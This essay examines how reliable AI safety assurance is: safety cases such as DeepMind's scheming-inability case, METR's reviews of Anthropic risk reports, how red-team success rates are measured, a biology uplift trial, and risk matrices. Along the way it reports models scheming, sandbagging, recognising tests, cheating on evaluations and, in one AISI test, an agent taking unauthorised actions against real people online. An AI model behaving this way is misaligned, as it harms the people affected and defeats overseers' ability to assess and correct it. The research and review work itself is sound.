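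There is little evidence on either side. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can go badly wrong, but one accident can't show how often this happens or whether the same engineers would have done better without a safety case. Leveson's remedy is also unproven. ACH similarly directs people's attention to contrary evidence, and it did not make analysts more accurate. Someone whose job is to show that a reactor is unsafe may exaggerate its faults. The regulator would then have to choose between two biased accounts, although that may still be better than having only one.

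### Checking the argument

Some errors in safety cases are errors of reasoning. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in real safety arguments and used them to build a taxonomy for people who write and review safety cases. Their work didn't establish how often reviewers miss these fallacies, or how often the systems turned out to be unsafe, since a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

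Many computer scientists have hoped that formal logic would help, because a computer can check a formal proof. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing all or part of a safety or security argument formally. Few of the papers explicitly claimed benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Formal logic also reduces the number of people who can read the argument.

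Graydon gives an example of a problem that logic can't fix. In a typical safety case, the author claims that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with every one they identified, and concludes that they have dealt with every hazard. This doesn't strictly follow, because the engineers may have missed one. The author can make the argument valid by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified". A computer would then accept the proof, but the reader would have the same reason to doubt the conclusion as before.

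Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. An assessor rates the evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the whole case. Graydon and Holloway, then at NASA, examined twelve such techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques and had no suitable example to start from for the other three.

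One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a technique that uses one part of a diagram to record how often a system fails and another to record how severe the failures are, and then combines the two. They imagined two systems, each with four ways of failing. The risk from each way of failing is its frequency multiplied by its severity.

| Frequency | Severity, system A | Risk, system A | Severity, system B | Risk, system B |
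|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁵ | 0.0001 | 10³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10³ | 0.0001 | 10⁵ | 0.01 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 |
| Total | | about 1 | | about 1,000,000 |

System B is about a million times as risky, because its worst failure is also its most frequent. But both systems have the same four frequencies and the same four severities. A technique that looks at the two lists separately can't see how they pair up, so it gives both systems the same score. (The paper prints the total for system A as 10, which doesn't affect the argument.)

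Another technique gave different results depending on how the hazards were grouped. Graydon and Holloway described a system with 21 hazards and made the evidence about one of them almost worthless. The calculated support for the claim that the system was safe fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed it. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the figure fell to 0.08. With a third technique, reducing an assessor's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered their confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

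These are extreme cases, chosen to break the formulas. A technique that fails on them might still give sensible answers for most real systems. But its proponents would have to show that it does, and Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to collect evidence from people. In one, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and said whether they thought a technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, which is evidence of face validity.

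The other attempt was an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. The researchers used these ratings both to set up their formula and to test it, so the test favored the formula. The formula's answers typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument.

When the students rated the same step a second time, their answers typically differed from their first ones by between 0.62 and 1.03 points. If professional reviewers are similarly inconsistent, the same person could judge a safety case noticeably differently on another day. However, the students were not professionals, and there were only about ten for each type of argument. Nobody knew the correct ratings either, so the experiment measured the ratings' consistency rather than their accuracy.

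Graydon and Holloway concluded that no one should rely on these calculations to decide whether a critical system goes into service until there is strong, direct evidence that they are trustworthy. They also warned that a number can look more authoritative than a verbal judgment supported by equally little evidence.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

AI developers have published few safety cases that outsiders can examine in detail. One is Google DeepMind's 2025 case that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model since superseded, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its surroundings. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

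*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an independent review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and criticising safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, had helped devise.

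Many of the defects the reviewers found were in the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind said that the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Search. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research. They found no systematic analysis of hazards and no explanation of why the doubts DeepMind itself had raised were acceptable.

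Their most interesting criticism concerns the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two accidents:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more.
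- In August 2012 an error in software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody was hiding anything in the Knight Capital or CrowdStrike failures. If one bad change can slip past ordinary controls by accident, a model that wanted to do harm might need access more than stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half of the $1 billion in their own definition of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage seems to be a good counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

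The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They judged the strength of evidence for a claim by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the two abilities on the tests DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them to the degree that would matter in deployment.

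An invented example shows how a clear test result can be weak evidence. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them would fail 50% of the time, either because the tests miss some of its abilities or because it deliberately underperforms. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A reviewer who was 50% confident that the model was harmless should become about 66% confident after seeing it fail, still well below what anyone would want before an important deployment. Barrett and colleagues gave no such figures for Gemini because they thought the inputs would be too subjective. The two reviewers who did this part of the work found it valuable as an exercise but said its results were not directly useful.

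DeepMind had set out its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find and challenge the premise about stealth, which is one of the benefits that Buhl and colleagues expected from safety cases. Barrett and colleagues say that their structured method enabled them to bring important concerns to light. But no second team reviewed the same evidence without the method, or in another format such as a risk report, so this review doesn't show how much the safety case or the structured method helped.

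Nobody had a complete list of the safety case's real faults, so the reviewers couldn't say what share of them they had found or how many of their criticisms were mistaken. DeepMind's conclusion may have been true despite the defects. The reviewers had also followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They would probably have made a long list of criticisms of a much better safety case too, so the length of their list is not a good measure of this one's quality.

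The closest thing to a comparison is in an appendix. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Barrett and colleagues report that many of the points they later developed were "immediately evident" at this stage, at least once they had pooled their notes. They could also already see that the case was incomplete. How much each person noticed depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety work.

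At the end, the team went back to its notes from the first reading and found four significant points that it had not pursued in the structured stage. One was that DeepMind's case treats scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it partially. Another was that a model wouldn't need stealth if the company's monitoring was poor.

This suggests that much of the value came from having several experienced people read the document independently and combine their notes, which would take far less than four person-months. Similarly, in the experiment with British analysts, averaging people's answers helped and ACH did not. The comparison is rough, though, because the reviewers had studied the structured method the week before, so their first reading was not entirely unstructured. Some of their best work also came later, including the search for counterexamples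 and the discovery that the sources DeepMind cited supported its premises less than it claimed.

How useful the later work was depends on the decision being made. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case for reasons they found very early, and asked for more information. A regulator who only has to send back an inadequate case may therefore need little more than a careful first reading. Deciding that a case is good enough to accept is harder, and this review provides no evidence about whether structure helps people do it.

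### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a series of expert checks, and parts of the risk reports read much like safety cases. For example, the section on misalignment (the possibility that a model acts on harmful goals of its own) in the August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

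| Review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low | Some claims about the models' inability to hide their reasoning were too confident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
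| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Best guess was that the risk was low | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | The July models automating research | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR assessed 16 of the report's claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

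They still rejected some of the reasons. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks partly because people could easily trick it into ignoring its rules. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. The process improved the document. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. But fewer faults in the text do not necessarily mean a better estimate of the risk, because Anthropic could fix a weak argument without changing its conclusion.

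The gap between conclusion and reasons was widest in May 2026, when METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but not because of the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026),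 METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

METR (2026) had relied on similar evidence two months earlier, in March. It said it would have been less confident about the risk of sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR worried that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it detected that they were tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

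METR sensibly drew on everything it knew, including weeks of experience with the model in public use, but people deciding whether to release a model don't have that experience. If expert reviewers needed it to be confident in the conclusion, the document would have been a weaker guide on the day of the decision than METR's eventual agreement suggests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

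The reason the risk is low affects how long that conclusion will remain true. If the models are too weak to do much harm, a more capable model could pose a high risk. A board that credited the safeguards instead might apply its verdict to the next model when it should do a new assessment.

METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low, so they can't show whether METR's reviewers would recognise a report that wrongly called a high risk low. Someone who approved every report without reading it would have reached the same overall verdicts. The reviewers did find the miscounted survey answer and the weak arguments, which is good evidence that they can find faults in a document, but weaker evidence that they can tell when its conclusion is false.

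METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, comes closest to a disagreement about a verdict. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers could build up a track record on this kind of question, because a threshold for research automation depends on things that people can measure sooner than a catastrophe. Someone would have to define the threshold precisely enough for both sides to agree afterwards on whether a model had crossed it.

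The terms of the reviews also make it hard for outsiders to judge METR's accuracy. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

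In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. She also thinks that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would have outside investigators focus on producing new evidence about the risks rather than on assessing a company's safety case. That would give reviewers better evidence, but a second team would need to review the same evidence independently to show how much the verdicts depend on who does the reviewing.

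## Do red-team protocols give repeatable and predictive findings?

A red-team exercise is most useful if a different team would find roughly the same faults, and if those faults are the ones that later matter. This applies whether the team is attacking a conclusion, as in intelligence agencies, or an AI system.

### Devil's advocates after the 1973 war

On 4 October 1973 US intelligence agencies reported that a major war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future. Two days later, the day Egypt and Syria attacked, an intelligence bulletin said that a military adventure would be suicidal for Syria's president. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies must build "an automatic challenge" into their analysis.

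Colby's staff tried using a devil's advocate three times, and in November 1974 they finished a study of how to make the role permanent. They relied mainly on interviews with current and former managers, most of whom opposed the idea. Some said that an advocate would take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was an act. Others worried about deadlines, or asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

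In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise under which a senior officer would normally argue against a paper only if it was unusually important, its judgments were controversial, or a mistake would have very serious consequences. No known record shows that Colby acted on this. The managers who would have had to work with a devil's advocate preferred to leave dissent to ordinary debate among analysts. According to the study, they were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. The study examined whether the idea was feasible, but not whether it would make the papers more accurate.

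In 1976 a presidential advisory board persuaded US intelligence agencies to let three outside teams reassess the evidence on Soviet forces. The teams that studied missile accuracy and air defences worked constructively with the agencies' analysts and attracted little notice. The team that studied Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, produced a long polemic that promptly leaked. The teams studied different topics, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a red team's findings can depend heavily on its members.

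Experiments on devil's advocacy have had conflicting results. The 2023 review that supported it cites studies since 1980 in which people made predictions or decisions, but the research that RAND cited sometimes found that people became more confident in their original view. In one comparison from that research, people who sincerely disagreed broadened others' thinking more than assigned advocates did. This fits the managers' complaint in 1974 that everyone knows the advocate is acting. An assigned advocate may help when they bring a group new information and do little when they only recite objections, but these results don't show whether that is so.

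### What an AI exercise leaves open

AI red teams don't have this problem with sincerity, because everyone can read any harmful answers they get from a model. Their results depend more on how the exercise is set up.

The organiser normally fixes which model the team attacks and what kinds of harm it looks for, but much else varies. The attackers may be biologists, security specialists, members of the public or another AI model. They may have the same access as a customer or use a version with some safeguards switched off, and they may work for an afternoon or a month. A person or program also has to decide which of the model's answers count as harmful.

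Limits on testing effort can greatly change the result. In mid-2026 AISI reported that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changed how capable the agents seemed and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. Some evaluators therefore report how much effort a test took. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to break some models' safeguards and hours to break others. These times are easier to interpret than a pass or fail, but they depend on the testers' skill as well as the models' defences.

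In 2024 Michael Feffer and others warned that such loosely defined red teaming could become "security theater". Researchers have since measured parts of the problem.

### When two success rates are comparable

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because studies usually report the share of harmful goals that the attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. A team that makes ten attempts at each goal and counts the best one has a much easier job than a team that makes one attempt.

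Suppose testers give two models the same 100 harmful requests. Model A gives a harmful answer to each request 5% of the time. Model B gives a harmful answer half the time to ten of the requests and never to the other 90.

| | One try per request | Best of ten tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 requests. Model A has a 5% chance of answering each request harmfully on any try. Model B has a 50% chance on ten of the requests and never answers the other 90 harmfully. On single tries, both models fail 5% of the time on average. Over ten tries, the chance that A answers a given request harmfully at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, while B still fails only on its ten weak requests. If A's developer reports the single-try rate and B's developer reports the share of requests that succeed at least once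 in ten tries, readers will see 5% for A and 10% for B. They will probably conclude that B is twice as vulnerable, although an attacker who tries each request ten times would succeed with about four times as many requests against A.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an old model. The researchers who devised the newer method reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for the other. But the 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so these figures can't establish whether the newer method is better.

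They also sent unmodified requests to a version of Llama 2 up to 50 times each, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Another study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than from the methods themselves.

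Both ways of counting are valid. The single-try rate describes what a casual user might come across, and the best-of-many rate describes what a determined attacker could get. If a safety report gives a rate without the number of tries, readers can't tell which one it is.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or used the program that judged the answers to decide what counted as harmful.

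Eight automated judges assessed the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The study's first author had labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) as successful attacks. The judges' attack success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

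A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and one who used only OpenAI's tool could conclude the opposite. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The two models were within a percentage point of each other under the other six judges.

A judge can also produce a plausible success rate while flagging the wrong answers. OpenAI's tool flagged 58 answers, or 5.6%, which is close to the human figure, but only 13 of them were among the 48 that the human had labelled as successes. Most of the others were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, but the remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 labelled successes.

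Wan and colleagues don't treat the human labels as the truth. The labels came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The models are also old, and all the requests came from one dataset. These are good reasons not to rank the judges on this evidence, but they don't justify dismissing the disagreement.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion that a faulty judge introduces. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be:

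(share of real successes it catches) × *a* + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed. On the first model's answers, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second model's answers, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks considerably safer, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

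False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will report a success rate of nearly 6%. About 85% of the attacks it counts as successful will have failed. A developer could then spend months improving a model's safeguards and see almost no change in the reported rate.

The requests can also be flawed. In one study, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, on requests meant to involve banned political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable, and answering an acceptable request is not a safety failure.

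Their criticism applies to comparisons between rates. They accept that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof" of harmful behaviour, regardless of how the team counted its attempts.

### What a clean result is worth

A review board often has to interpret a red-team exercise that found nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, and testers try 520 independent requests without getting a harmful answer. The probability of this is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, if the rate is 1%, and 0.995⁵²⁰, or about 7.4%, if the rate is 0.5%. The clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate over the higher one.

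If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities become 59% and 77%. The result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so a board that began undecided should be about 56% confident that its model is the safer one. The number of requests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. At a rate of 1%, it takes 458 clean requests for the result to be ten times as likely from the safer model, but at one in 100,000 it would take about 460,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

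A skilled team can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of requests. In an example with invented rates, Kaur imagines a team that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 requests from a fixed list would give when the harm rate is 0.1%. But if the team also breaks safe models 90% of the time, its failure doesn't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A board therefore needs to know how often the team breaks each kind of model, which would require testing the team on models with known faults.

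A second team can also help show how much the first one missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, we can estimate that the first team found about a third of all the faults, because it found five of the second team's 15. The total would then be about 60, and the two teams together found 30 of them. In practice, both teams would probably find the easy faults first, so the true total would be higher.

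### Behaviour outside the test

The same test can give different results from run to run. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A run picked at random would have had a 92% chance of missing the behaviour. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate varied between models, however, since 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

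It is hard to say what these runs predict about ordinary use. AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI also reported in July finding cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. If a model solves a task by breaking the rules, its score may overstate its skill, and the cheating may reveal a more worrying problem with its behaviour.

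Red-team findings are even less predictive when models can recognise tests, because they may behave differently when they think nobody is testing them. AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could tell tests from real use when prompted, and in April 2026 it said models' growing awareness of evaluation was a concern for its methods. A model that has spotted a test can behave well on every request, so sending more requests doesn't solve the problem, and Kaur's calculation no longer holds. More realistic tests might help, and researchers have built a simulated workplace that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish from a real one.

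### A laboratory check on biological risk tests

Developers often judge biological risk partly by how well a model answers difficult questions about laboratory work. Leading models beat experts on some of these tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) checked whether high scores translate into practical help for beginners.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers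 also recorded success on individual tasks, the time taken and progress through intermediate steps. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | .759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | .059 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but other measures favoured it more. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

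This suggests that written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models would help beginners. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the researchers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. The work would have been harder if participants had needed to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but people with more training might get much more out of a model. The models tested are also now well out of date.

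The trial also can't show whether models with higher scores on the written tests give more help, because participants could switch freely between models. Finding out would take several trials with models of different ability. The trial didn't include a red team either, so it can't show whether expert red-teamers' judgments of the risk would have been more accurate than the written test results.

The trial did, however, test human judgment. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They therefore expected the AI group's success rate to be a little over double the internet group's, which can't be ruled out because the trial's confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. But they overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold. A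 developer that had relied on these forecasters to interpret its biological tests would have had good reason to lower their estimates, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

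## Do risk matrices rank risks correctly?

A risk matrix only turns estimates of likelihood and severity into a rank. Anyone can check part of its performance by using arithmetic to compare the rank with those estimates, and the two sometimes disagree.

### From two estimates to a rank

A risk matrix might have five bands on each axis, numbered 1 to 5. Probability runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and loss runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. A risk's score is the product of its two band numbers. The usual measure of a risk's true size is its expected loss, which is the probability times the loss.

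| Risk | Probability | Loss | Bands | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 15.2 |
| B | 0.41 | 21 | 3 and 2 | 6 | 8.6 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is about 1.8 times as large. A lies near the top of both its bands, while B lies just above the bottom of its own.

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. One fault he described is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Expected losses in A's cell run from 4 to 16. The compression is much worse in the lowest probability band, which includes both a one-in-ten and a one-in-ten-million chance. Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe would fall in that band.

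Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late. A grid with two bands on each axis shows why the share is low. The ranking is certain only if one hazard is in the top cell and the other is in the bottom cell, because the expected losses in all other pairs of cells overlap. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, that happens for one pair in eight. Finer grids do better. The five-by-five grid above is certain to rank about 54% of such pairs correctly, provided users keep every score separate instead of merging them into three colours. It will also rank many of the remaining pairs correctly, but users can't tell which ones from the scores.

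A matrix can even do worse than chance. Eight to Late explains that this can happen when probability falls as impact rises. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides probability at 0.5 and loss at 50:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| In between | 0.35 | 40 | Low | 14 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 65 | Medium | 6.5 |

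In all three cases, the probability plus one hundredth of the loss equals 0.75. Among hazards that fit this pattern, every "low" one has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. Whenever the matrix gives two of them different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

Severe harms are usually rarer than mild ones, so the condition is realistic, though real hazards seldom fit it exactly. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu looked at real data on infections from blood transfusions and confirmed that the problem occurs, but found its practical scope limited in that case. Cox's result is a good reason not to trust a matrix blindly, but it doesn't show that most matrices in use are worse than guessing.

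### How the choice of scores changes the ranking

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel argued in 2014 that risk matrices produce arbitrary rankings, because the order of the risks can depend on scoring choices that nobody has justified. Suppose risk C is in the lowest likelihood band and the highest severity band, while risk D is in the second likelihood band and the third severity band.

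| Scoring rule | Risk C | Risk D | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the bands 1 to 5 and multiply | 5 | 6 | D |
| Number the bands 1 to 5 and add | 6 | 5 | C |
| Number the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and multiply | 625 | 125 | C |

If each band stands for five times the likelihood or severity of the one below, the last rule is right and C is five times as large a risk. The most common rule, multiplying scores of 1 to 5, ranks the rare catastrophe below a fairly ordinary problem.

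Thomas and colleagues studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry, where they are standard. According to JPT's *Risk management*, a synopsis of their paper in a petroleum engineering magazine, they started with 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and narrowed them to 30 that recommended matrices as best practice and included an example. They found no study showing that matrices improve decisions. Much the same happened with SATs, where people came to treat wide use as a substitute for evidence.

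The people filling in the matrix also add errors. Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, found that 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. If that held on both axes independently, 56% of risks would fall in four of the 25 cells, and the matrix would barely distinguish between them.

### How people read a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether a matrix helps its readers, using two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short paragraph of text. The matrix's bands grew roughly fivefold at each step, as in the UK government's National Risk Register. Participants answered basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks. In one of the harder questions,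 a local council had reduced several risks, and participants had to say which one's likelihood had fallen the most.

The first experiment had 1,426 participants and compared text with three shapes of matrix.

| Format | Average score on harder questions (out of 18) |
|---|---|
| Text | 7.21 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with cells that grow towards the top right | 7.75 |

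Only the matrix with growing cells was significantly better than text (p = .038), and the benefit was small. People answered most of the basic questions correctly but got well under half of the harder ones right in every format.

The second experiment, with 1,273 participants, also varied the labels, and these affected scores far more than whether people had a matrix at all. People who saw bands numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39 on the harder questions, compared with 7.61 for those who saw bands numbered 1 to 5. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could more or less read off the larger numbers. But the benefit remained large when the researchers left those questions out.

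These experiments are better than most of those on ACH because they had many more participants and their questions had correct answers. But they tested how well people read a finished matrix, not whether a team judges risks more accurately by filling one in. Most participants had no experience with matrices. Among those who did, the first experiment found no effect of format, though there may have been too few of them to detect one.

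In a Winton Centre leaflet, the same Cambridge group reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour of cell to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. In the five-by-five grid above, cutting a probability from 0.41 to 0.39 moves a risk into a lower band, but a cut nine times as large, from 0.39 to 0.21, doesn't. A company that wants its chart to look better therefore has a reason to pay for the smaller cut. The researchers advise against using colour when the aim is to inform people.

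### Where AI developers use matrices

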